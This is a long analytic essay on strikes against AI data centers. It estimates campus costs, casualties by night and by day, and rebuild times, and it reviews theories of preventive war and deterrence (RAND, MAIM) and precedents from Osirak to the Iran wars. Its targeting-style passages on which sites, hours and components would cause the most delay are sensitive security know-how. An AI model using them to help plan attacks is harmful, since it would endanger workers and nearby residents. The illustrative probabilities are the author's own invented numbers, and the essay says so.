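An outage can kill people by delaying urgent care. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centers lost their systems for hours. It is hard to prove that an outage caused a death. When ransomware forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn ambulances away in 2020, a woman died after a longer journey to another city. Prosecutors concluded that they could not show that the delay had killed her. After a strike, a government could blame such deaths on the attacker or call the link unproven, depending on whether it wanted to retaliate.

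Power cuts have a clearer death toll. Epidemiologists attributed about 90 additional deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003. A strike on a campus would do similar harm only if it also brought down the surrounding grid. Grid operators can usually manage the sudden loss of a data center's demand. In July 2024, a power line fault led about 60 data centers in northern Virginia to disconnect at once, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators cut generation and avoided a blackout. Destroying a substation that also supplies a city would be worse.

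### What a gigawatt costs

Three of the big campuses each cost about $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts and $39.3 billion, Abilene at 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion, and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion. These figures are Epoch AI's estimates, not the owners' accounts, and probably rest on similar cost assumptions, so their close agreement is weaker evidence of the true cost than it seems.

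Other estimates differ partly because "a gigawatt" can mean several things. The figures above are per gigawatt of IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power ($30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else), or about $30 billion per gigawatt of the whole facility's power. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion and Nvidia $50 to 60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure probably reflected future generations of chips.

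The power figures are uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. If the power estimate for Colossus 2 were wrong by a factor of 1.4, and the cost estimate were wrong in proportion, the data center would cost $26 billion or $50 billion, depending on the direction of the error.

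### How long replacement would take

According to Epoch AI's summary of SpaceX's stock market filing, Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 Nvidia processors, which came into use between about October 2025 and June 2026. The company presumably ordered them well in advance. To replace them after a strike, it would have to wait behind other buyers, or persuade Nvidia or the government to give it chips meant for someone else.

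Large power transformers could take longer to replace than the chips. Few factories make them, usually to order, and American buyers in 2025 commonly waited two to three years for one. SpaceXAI avoided some of the wait for grid power by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A government could also requisition enough transformers from other projects to repair one campus, but not ten, so the delay would depend on how many sites the attacker hit.

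The sites Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. Colossus 2, built next to an existing building, went from land clearing to 946 megawatts of IT power in under 16 months. Rebuilding after a strike might take longer if the threat of another attack made workers and insurers hard to find, or less time if the company was backed by emergency powers.

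### Lost revenue, share prices and growth

Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a 340-megawatt site in the same city, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing $15 billion a year by the full capacity of both sites gives $11.7 million per megawatt, or about $11 billion a year for Colossus 2. The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with other users. An idle site would save its owner little, since the assumptions in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center imply an electricity bill of only about $600 million a year.

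Shareholders could lose more than the campus cost if investors decided that other campuses were at risk. A 5% fall in the shares of one $2 trillion company would erase $100 billion. Share prices might recover within days if no second strike came, but the burned chips would be a permanent loss. Commercial property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so the owner and its lenders would probably ask the government to pay.

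American economic growth depends more on total AI investment than on any one site. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the American economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the contribution of this spending, since much of the equipment is imported and imports are subtracted from gross domestic product (GDP). Destroying Colossus 2 would cost about 0.1% of a year's American GDP, and rebuilding it would count as new output. Growth would suffer seriously only if companies across the country stopped building data centers.

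### One campus, by night and by day

Suppose the target is a campus like Colossus 2 in September 2026, with 946 megawatts running and another building under construction. Suppose it has 1,000 permanent staff, half working weekday hours and half covering shifts that keep about 120 people there at all times. Suppose also that 1,500 builders are there by day, which is JLARC's figure for one building at the height of construction, and 150 by night. The share of people who would die is a guess, because nobody has yet fired a large salvo of missiles at a full AI campus.

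| Assumption | Night, with warning | Day, without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff present | 120 | 600 |
| Builders present | 150 | 1,500 |
| Share who leave in time | 90% | None |
| People still there | 27 | 2,100 |
| Share of those killed | 5% | 5% |
| **Deaths on the campus** | **about 1** | **about 105** |

If 1% of the people there were killed, the daytime toll would fall to about 20. If 20% were killed, it would pass 400, which is conceivable if a missile hit a crowded lunch tent. At night, if no one received the warning, all 270 people would still be on the campus and the toll would rise to about 14. A finished campus with 50 staff might lose one or two people even by day.

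The table leaves out people who live near the campus. At night the campus is empty but families nearby are at home, so a stray missile could kill 30 people even if the attacker meant to kill nobody. Warning only the campus would not protect these families.

The financial loss would be about the same at either hour. If every hall burned, the owner would lose $35.8 billion in equipment and buildings, plus about $14 billion in rent over 16 months of rebuilding. The $50 billion total slightly overstates the loss, because the new chips would outlast the used ones they replaced. If the attacker wrecked only half of the buildings and of the power and cooling equipment, repairs would cost under $6 billion, based on Epoch AI's split between hardware and other costs, but the site might still be idle for a year. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, so a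 total loss then would have been about a third larger.

### Compared with a refinery, a power station and an aircraft carrier

| Asset | Approximate cost | Approximate time to build |
|---|---|---|
| AI campus, 946 megawatts | $36 billion | Under 16 months |
| Dangote oil refinery, Nigeria, one of the world's largest | $20 billion | 7 years |
| Gas power station, 1 gigawatt | $2 billion | 2 to 3 years, once the turbines are available |
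| Two new nuclear reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, 2.2 gigawatts | $35 billion | 11 years |
| USS Gerald R. Ford, without its aircraft | $13 billion | 8 years |

An AI campus costs as much as a pair of nuclear reactors, but it loses value much faster than a reactor or a refinery, which can run for decades. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $13 billion a year if the computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion a year if it lasts seven. A campus bombed three years after opening might therefore have already lost most of its value, unless its owner had kept installing new chips.

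The price also doesn't reflect how many people would suffer. Losing a big refinery can leave drivers without fuel, and losing a power station on a strained grid can leave homes without heat, but losing a site used only to train AI would mostly hurt its owner, customers and investors. The carrier has about 4,500 people aboard, and sinking it would probably kill more Americans than any plausible strike on a data center campus.

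### Why a strike with few deaths could still seem grave

Governments also value these sites because they expect AI to make them more powerful. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026), David Deptula, a retired American general who heads an air power institute, calls data a "strategic asset" and says that a shortfall in computing capacity "could be catastrophic" in a future war. The article also reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that AI software the military relied on might stop working during a fight. The software was Anthropic's, though nothing public shows that the Pentagon's work runs at Colossus 2. If such a site burned, a president might care less about the one dead guard than about whether the armed forces could still plan their next operation.

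Political leaders have also told the public that the sites are vital. When Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, he said, "we have an emergency. We have to get this stuff built." That would make it awkward to treat a strike on Abilene as only a financial loss. But Ma points out that Trump has also described his tariffs and a White House ballroom as crucial to national security, and that many Americans oppose new data centers. Their opposition might soften the reaction to a strike, though people who protest against a data center might not accept a foreign country bombing it.

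Low casualties have made it easier for leaders to hold back before. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike after learning that it could kill about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, killing about 25 people, and within a week of the contractor's death it killed Iran's most prominent general, Qassem Soleimani. Iran answered with ballistic missiles against Al Asad, an Iraqi base that housed American troops, but warned the Iraqi government first. The troops took shelter. More than 100 suffered brain injuries, but nobody died, and Trump did not retaliate.

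Those cases suggest that a single death can matter more than the price of what was destroyed. They are imperfect guides to a strike on a data center in Texas or China, because the drone and the base were military targets outside the United States and the data center would cost hundreds of times more than the drone.

Leaders might also have to decide how to respond before they knew how many people had died. Chow describes many layers of contractors and subcontractors at Abilene, so no single employer could quickly say who had been inside. The first reports would probably mention the 8,000 people who had worked there, even if the site had been nearly empty. An attacker that gave a warning and struck at night would be relying on the other government to wait for an accurate count.

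## When would a government be tempted to strike, and what would it gain?

Leaders who launch a preventive attack choose to fight now because they expect to be weaker later, even if their rival has no hostile plans. Leaders who launch a pre-emptive attack believe an enemy assault is hours or days away and try to strike first. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described preventive war as a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to leave its neighbours alone, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. A neighbour that doubts the promise may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

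### What makes a preventive attack tempting

Two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute that does much of its work for the US government, have applied this reasoning to AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, leave aside whether AGI is technically close and ask how governments would behave if rapid progress towards it continued. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables from the version that RAND published later (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

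- The shift in the balance of power that leaders expect. A large, fast and lasting shift is more frightening than a small one or one that a latecomer could reverse.
- How well an attack would work. Bombing is more attractive if it would stop the rival's project for ten years than if it would stop it for six months.
- What the attack would cost, including the rival's retaliation.
- Whether leaders think conflict with this rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as extortionate demands once the rival is stronger.

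The fourth variable, the chance of nuclear war without a strike, can change a decision even if nothing about the AI has changed. Suppose a president thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will reach AGI first and use it to end the country's independence, and that a strike would halve that chance. Suppose also that the chance of nuclear war after a strike would be 8%, and that the president considers such a war equally bad. If there were no risk of nuclear war otherwise, the strike would be a poor bet, because it would add eight percentage points of risk to remove five. But if the president believes the two countries already have a 6% chance of fighting a nuclear war over something else, the strike adds only two points and starts to look sensible. These numbers are invented, and no leader will have good ones, but the example shows why the same data center could be safe in a period of calm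 relations and in danger during a crisis over Taiwan.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. The odds fall if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as electricity did, because states that are behind have time to catch up. Since the decision depends on what leaders believe, a government could bomb a project that would never have produced AGI, much as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

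Clark sees a dilemma in this for people who work on AI policy. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the world, they may also convince them that a rival's data center is worth a war, but if they keep quiet, leaders will be unprepared. He doesn't resolve the dilemma, though he notes that most people would find it crazy to keep officials uninformed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that most of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge one another, so faster development could make relations more stable. But if Burdette and Demelash are right about what drives attacks, a fast arrival is also when a rival would feel most pressure to act. Kreps' argument works best if the uncertain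 years are long and the final step is too short for anyone to plan a raid.

### Would the leader strike, or the state that is behind?

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Discussions of this subject usually imagine the second case, in which a desperate laggard bombs the leader.

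Their four variables suggest why. A state that already has AGI may be militarily stronger because of it, so it has less to fear from retaliation. It also knows what the technology can do, because it has a working example. The state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent, relying on intelligence reports about a machine that may not exist yet. By this reasoning, if an American company built AGI and a Chinese one were a year behind, the Chinese data centers would be in more danger than the American ones had been a year earlier.

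The one close precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power. Some American officials and commentators argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but President Truman did not attack. This supports the low odds more than it supports the ranking. One case is weak evidence, though, and Truman's arsenal was small for most of that period, so a leader with a more complete advantage might choose differently.

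In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the AI race, teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the developers' finding that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying what the game calls radically transformative AI. The developers say this concern has been rising over time. Teams also used cyberattacks widely, mostly for spying, and several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time.

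If several states usually arrive together, as in that last result, a lagging state that bombs the leading one is fighting to prevent a monopoly that would probably not have lasted. The game is weak evidence of what real governments would do, since players know that nobody will die and may attack partly to see what happens. But players do make choices under pressure against opponents who respond, which a list of variables can't capture.

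RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race more formally. It starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Self-interested players therefore end up in mutual sabotage, the dominant equilibrium, although both would be better off with mutual cooperation, which gives the most economic growth.

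Game theorists usually expect cooperation to be easier when the players meet repeatedly, since a cheat today can be punished tomorrow. AGI could weaken that effect. Suppose each side gets 3 points a year when both cooperate, 1 when both sabotage, and 5 in a year when it cheats and the other doesn't. If each side threatens to stop cooperating forever after a betrayal, cooperation holds as long as both value next year's points at least half as much as this year's, because (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) is 0.5. Now suppose that cheating at the right moment yields a weapon worth 20 points. The threshold rises to (20 − 3) ÷ (20 − 1), or about 0.9, and only very patient governments would keep the deal. The RAND paper adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the basic game, and reports that each of them worsens competition and instability.

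The result assumes that each country acts as a single player with fixed payoffs and that nobody can verify a promise in time. Still, it is a useful warning that an equilibrium can be one in which both countries sabotage each other and neither holds back out of fear.

### What destroying the chips would buy

Burdette and Demelash's second variable, how well an attack would work, has received less attention than the politics. A simulation of missile strikes on American and Chinese computing power suggests that even extensive strikes would delay a determined country's progress towards superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

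The simulation's target is the amount of "effective compute" a state would need to train an AI better than human AI researchers, or one that far exceeds people at everything. Effective compute is the number of calculations a training run uses, adjusted for how well the software uses them. For example, an algorithm that achieves the same result with half as many calculations doubles the effective compute of every chip. The growth of the world's AI computing comes from a published forecast, and Epoch AI's records of individual sites help to divide it between countries. China's share is roughly 14% at the start and 9% by the time of the strikes, assuming the United States partly closes the routes by which Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent chips. In the simulation, software improves faster when researchers have more chips for experiments. The simulation then removes chips from this forecast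 and measures how much later each country reaches the target.

| What the attacker hits | Effect on the defender's progress |
|---|---|
| The largest data centers, destroying 50 to 90% of existing chips | Very little, because new chips soon replace the lost ones |
| The factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both at once | A similar peak, which shrinks more slowly if the attack comes late |
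| Both, followed by the destruction of 90% of new chips every month | The longest delay |

The first row follows from how fast the stock of chips grows. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it overnight, leaving 10 units out of 100. Over the next year its suppliers deliver the 100 new units they were going to deliver anyway, which brings it to 110. It is then about ten months behind where it would have been. Two years after the strike the gap is about four months, and after three years it is about two. If the attacker was worried about a model due to be trained three years after the strike, the country would be only about two months behind when it trained that model.

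This assumes that deliveries continue. A single company that lost its main campus would take much longer to recover. But a government worried about superintelligence is trying to stop a whole country, and that country's other campuses would already be under construction.

The defender can shorten the delay further by pooling its surviving chips. Many of a country's chips are normally used to answer customers' questions or recommend videos, or belong to companies that are not trying to build AGI. In the simulation, a government under attack takes 90% of the surviving chips and of all later ones and gives them to the leading laboratory, which uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip factories.

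An attack on a country's data centers could leave its leading AI company with more computing for research if the government responded by giving that company most of the surviving chips. Suppose the company owns 30% of the country's chips and, as the simulation assumes, spends 37% of its computing on customers. That leaves it about 19% of the national total for research. An attacker then destroys 60% of all the chips in the country, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest, all for research. The company now has 36% of the original total for research, nearly twice what it had before the attack. The pooled chips would be less useful than one large cluster because they would sit in scattered buildings with slow links between them, but they could still run many experiments. A milder attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan to cut off chips, could backfire in the same way if it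 frightened the US government into concentrating the country's computing.

In the simulation, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. It is hard to say how far to trust that figure, which rests on forecasts of chip supply and on the idea that AI will greatly speed up AI research. That speedup favours the defender because bombing can't destroy better algorithms. The figure also assumes that the defending government pays to keep building at the planned rate. The delay could be longer if investors refused to fund billion-dollar data centers that might be attacked, though the Iranian attacks in the Gulf did not stop construction there.

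### Why one strike would probably not be enough

A government would be most tempted to strike if it could hit a handful of buildings, announce that it had finished and offer talks, giving the other side an excuse not to escalate. The simulation suggests that this option hardly exists. A delay of several years would require hitting dozens of targets, including data centers on the rival's mainland and the factories that supply them. Many of those sites have several halls, substations or grid connections that an attacker would have to hit separately. The attacker would also have to bomb new sites as they opened, or the delay would shrink. The choice is therefore between a campaign lasting years and a single raid that gains months. The amount of delay caused by the raids on nuclear reactors is also disputed, but those sites were few and hard to replace.

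Striking the most important chip factories would also hurt the attacker, because they belong to TSMC in Taiwan. An American president would be bombing a partner's main industry, which American companies also depend on. A Chinese leader would be attacking an island that Beijing claims as its own, and would damage the supply of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rely on. China would also have to hit many more sites than the United States would, with fewer ways of reaching them without nuclear weapons. Because China has fewer sites, it would lose a larger share of them if Washington answered in kind, and might end up further behind than before.

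The attacker also faces a timing problem. Strikes on chip factories do the most damage years before anyone is close to superintelligence, when the rival still needs chips that haven't been made. At that stage, hardly any leader would believe the danger was great enough to justify a strike. By the time the evidence is convincing, the rival already has most of the chips it needs.

The delay might be worth less than it appears. People who want to slow AI down because it could escape human control hope that researchers will use the extra years to make it safe. But a country under bombardment would probably move its projects into guarded military sites and rush to build AI that could defeat the attacker. Even if the attacker had struck because it feared domination, the strike would give its rival a reason to dominate it.

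### Dispersal, hardening and stolen models

RAND recommends reducing the temptation by making attacks less effective. In a passage that Clark quotes, it calls for "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Companies already have commercial reasons to disperse, since few places can supply a gigawatt of power quickly. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. Dispersal gives an attacker more targets to hit and makes it harder to know when it has destroyed enough of them.

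Hardening a data center helps less. The owner can put the chips underground or behind thick concrete, but a site that draws a gigawatt of electricity also has to shed a gigawatt of heat, so the cooling equipment and power lines stay exposed. Hardening protects only the chips, which the owner can then move, as Yandex says it did with its supercomputers.

Both measures could provoke an attack while they are under way. A rival that sees construction may conclude that it must strike soon or lose the chance, which is the same fear that tempts leaders to attack preventively. Defences built early, before anyone thinks AGI is near, are less likely to provoke an attack than defences built in a rush.

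Bombing is least useful against a model that already exists. Developers store a trained model as weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Any competent company keeps copies somewhere else, so an attack after training finishes destroys only the machines running the model, not the model itself. Losing those machines can still matter, because a country needs a great many chips to run thousands of copies as automated researchers.

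A state that is behind could steal the leader's model weights instead of bombing its data centers. Theft would give that state roughly what the leader has, at much less risk than a missile strike. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly, a leader that discovers the theft might bomb the data centers where the thief runs the stolen model.

### Does expecting sabotage restrain the race?

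MAIM's central claim is that governments will anticipate all this and hold back. Wildeford lays out the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* before rejecting it. According to the argument, whoever builds superintelligence first can use it to improve its cyber weapons, battlefield strategy and military research until even nuclear-armed opponents can't seriously resist. China would rather risk a war than accept that, and the United States would feel the same in China's place, so each would sabotage the other's attempt to build it first.

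In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome a nuclear deterrent. Governments can keep the computers that control their missiles off any outside network, which rules out the obvious cyberattacks. Swarms of tiny drones might try to jam missile silos with small explosions, but some would fail, and potentially dozens of nuclear weapons would survive. A country that expects to keep dozens of usable warheads has less reason to start a war over a data center.

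This seems to me the most important disagreement in the debate, and it concerns weapons that nobody has built. A defender of MAIM could reply that a superintelligent economy might manufacture thousands of interceptors and shoot down any remaining warheads. Delaney also considers whether a sudden jump in AI ability could surprise China, and thinks it unlikely because progress has been so steady. Chinese leaders might act even if they only doubted their deterrent, without being certain it was failing, especially during a crisis when they had bad information.

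Critics have also asked whether a state could tell when to strike. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this MAIM's observability problem. Satellite pictures can show roughly how much power a campus uses, but they can't show what its chips are doing or whether its algorithms have improved. Spies could fill some of the gaps, but companies that fear theft will try to keep them out.

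Even with good intelligence, most of the projects a government struck could be harmless. Suppose that one in twenty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly identifies nine in ten of those bids but also flags one in ten of the harmless projects. Out of 200 projects, it would flag nine real bids and 19 harmless projects. If the government bombed every flagged site, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. The owner of a harmless project would learn that restraint had not protected it, and would lose that reason for restraint.

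Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles on submarines so that they could retaliate after any attack, which made attacking pointless. MAIM, by contrast, works only while each side's data centers remain easy to destroy. Every government and data center owner has a reason to protect them, and each step they take to do so weakens the deterrent.

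The best reply to the critics comes from *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. It argues that superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone writes papers about deterrence. In its view, no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance, so threats of sabotage are coming anyway, but governments could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence with the right stabilising measures. The MAIM proposal suggests some of these measures, including agreeing in advance on the order of responses, from spying up to bombing, and building large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

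The reply is a persuasive answer to the view that states can simply decline to threaten each other, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. RAND's game theory paper also ends in mutual sabotage, but there the sabotage is carried out and leaves both countries worse off. Restraint requires each government to believe that racing would fail. If bombing would cause a delay of only a year or two, and pooling chips would recover some of that time, a government that badly wants superintelligence might decide to accept the damage and keep going. Milder threats, such as cyberattacks or sanctions, could still deter it if they were easy enough to carry out and harmful enough to matter. Nobody has yet measured how much delay they would cause.

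### Alternatives to threatening an attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND commentators, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Each side would limit its own most alarming projects, give the other reasons to believe it had done so, and be able to withstand a shock if the other cheated.

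Mazarr's approach also has the observability problem, because governments need to be able to see each other's restraint. But mistakes do less harm. A government that wrongly suspects a campus of breaking an understanding can ask about it, and the worst result is a dispute between the two governments. Diplomatic conditions have improved a little. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS.

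In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies less on the rival's cooperation, inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and disruption, and would prepare to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The goal is to get the country through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

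Rideout conflicts with MAIM because it protects data centers, while MAIM depends on their staying exposed. If Rideout worked, it would lower the first of Burdette and Demelash's variables as well as the second. An American president confident of surviving a Chinese lead would have less reason to bomb China, and a Chinese leader would know that bombing America would achieve little. But China's leaders may not feel reassured by a country that is racing ahead while becoming impossible to sabotage. Rideout also would not reassure those who, like Yudkowsky, fear AI itself, since a well-protected data center would be harder to stop.

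## What followed earlier strikes on nuclear programs?

Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country struck back. Strategists call such strikes counterproliferation raids, which are limited attacks meant to stop or delay another state's nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program. A government that wanted to bomb an AI data center without starting a war would probably cite these two. But Iran answered the June 2025 strikes on its nuclear program with hundreds of missiles, and a larger war began less than nine months later.

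### Osirak, 1981

France supplied the Osirak reactor to Iraq for peaceful research at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and international inspectors had access to it. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear bombs. Israeli jets bombed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started running. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a historical survey by Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University.

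Iraq did not retaliate for the raid on Osirak, even though Israel announced it the next day and Saddam could not pretend that nothing had happened. He had little capacity for a second war, having invaded Iran nine months earlier. Iranian jets had already attacked Osirak once, doing minor damage. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in reply and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither showed much interest. In response to the raid, the UN Security Council condemned Israel, and the United States delayed the delivery of fighter jets to Israel by some months. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, during the Gulf War, but they landed far from the target.

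Historians still disagree about how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Its defenders usually argue that Saddam had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the raid and started one because of it. The Iraqis had to take a slower, more difficult technical route and managed the work badly, but ten years later they were close to being able to build a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. Sceptics also point out that Osirak was poorly designed for making plutonium, and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating.

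Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid delayed Iraq and also gave it a reason to build the weapon that Israel feared.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that in March agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was out. They copied secret files from his computer and left in under an hour. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, so Israel attacked alone. Syria never published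 a death toll, and later press reports that about ten North Korean workers died remain unconfirmed.

Israeli planners looked for ways to make it easy for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Psychologists who had profiled him for the Israeli army argued that he might hold back if Israel did not corner him by publicly claiming the strike. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial", as The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* recounts from Makovsky's reporting. Assad also had a record of keeping the border with Israel quiet. After the raid he said that the jets had hit an unused military building, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

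Assad had his own reason to stay silent, because he could not complain about losing the reactor without admitting he had built it in secret. The United States published its intelligence in April 2008, more than seven months after the raid, and Syria still did not respond. Israel did not confirm the raid until 2018.

Assad's government responded differently in October 2008, allowing large street protests against the United States after American forces crossed the border to attack al-Qaeda and killed several civilians. The reactor was worth far more to Assad than anything he lost in that operation, so publicity and civilian deaths seem to have affected his public response more than the value of the target did. Iraq's restraint in 1981 shows that silence isn't always necessary for restraint, but it probably helped in Syria.

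The claim that a strike delayed a nuclear program is easiest to defend for al-Kibar. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. Civil war broke out in 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State group held the area where the reactor had stood.

### Iran, June 2025

Iran's program was much larger than Iraq's or Syria's, with sites across the country and an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. It had also survived sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm. By 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade material for one bomb within a week, according to *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the same analysis, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had probably not decided to build a weapon. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement.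 Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the deadline and a few days before the next round of talks.

Siasat Daily's *At least 606 killed in Iran, 28 in Israel*, an Indian report on the war, describes about 1,500 Israeli and American air strikes in twelve days. The targets included eight nuclear facilities. Israel also killed senior generals and 14 nuclear scientists. American bombers took part on one night, 22 June, and hit the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, where 28 people died. Iran first counted 606 dead on its own side. The government later raised this to at least 1,060, while the Washington-based group Human Rights Activists counted 1,190, including 436 civilians, according to TRT Global, a Turkish broadcaster.

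Iran responded separately to the American raid, firing missiles on 23 June at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East, after warning that they were coming. Nobody was hurt, Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day. Iran could tell its people that it had struck an American base, while the absence of deaths made it easier for Trump to justify not retaliating. Iran had also given advance warning of its missile strike after the killing of Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

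Iran was much less careful in its replies to Israel during the same two weeks. The American raid was over in a night, while Israel kept bombing and killing commanders. A symbolic reply makes sense when the attacker has finished, but much less sense when the attacker will strike again. A government trying to hold back a rival's AI by bombing would have to strike repeatedly.

Trump said that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear program. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested a delay of only months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute that defends the strikes, predicted that Iran would fail to restart its program, as it says Iraq and Syria had. The strikes closed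 the plants, but Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of its highly enriched uranium.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei and much of the military leadership on the first day. Iran fired at Israel within hours. It then attacked American bases, shipping and the Gulf states, including the Amazon data centers there, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most traffic. Six American soldiers died in an attack on a port in Kuwait. The strikes had killed 1,332 people in Iran by the end of the first week, according to *Месяц войны США и Израиля против Ирана 2026* ("A month of the US and Israeli war against Iran", 2026), by the Russian news site Вестник Кавказа. Iranian officials said more than 170 people died in a girls' school in the southern city of Minab.

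The June ceasefire came 108 days into the war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* lists the nuclear program, the strait and sanctions among the disputes that remain unresolved. Sputnik's Arabic service, a Russian state outlet, reported that President Masoud Pezeshkian said in December that 5,000 innocent Iranians had been killed. MilitarySpend's *Iran War Casualties* (2026), an unsigned tracker, gave a range of 9,047 to 18,371 dead on all sides by October, which is too wide to rely on either end.

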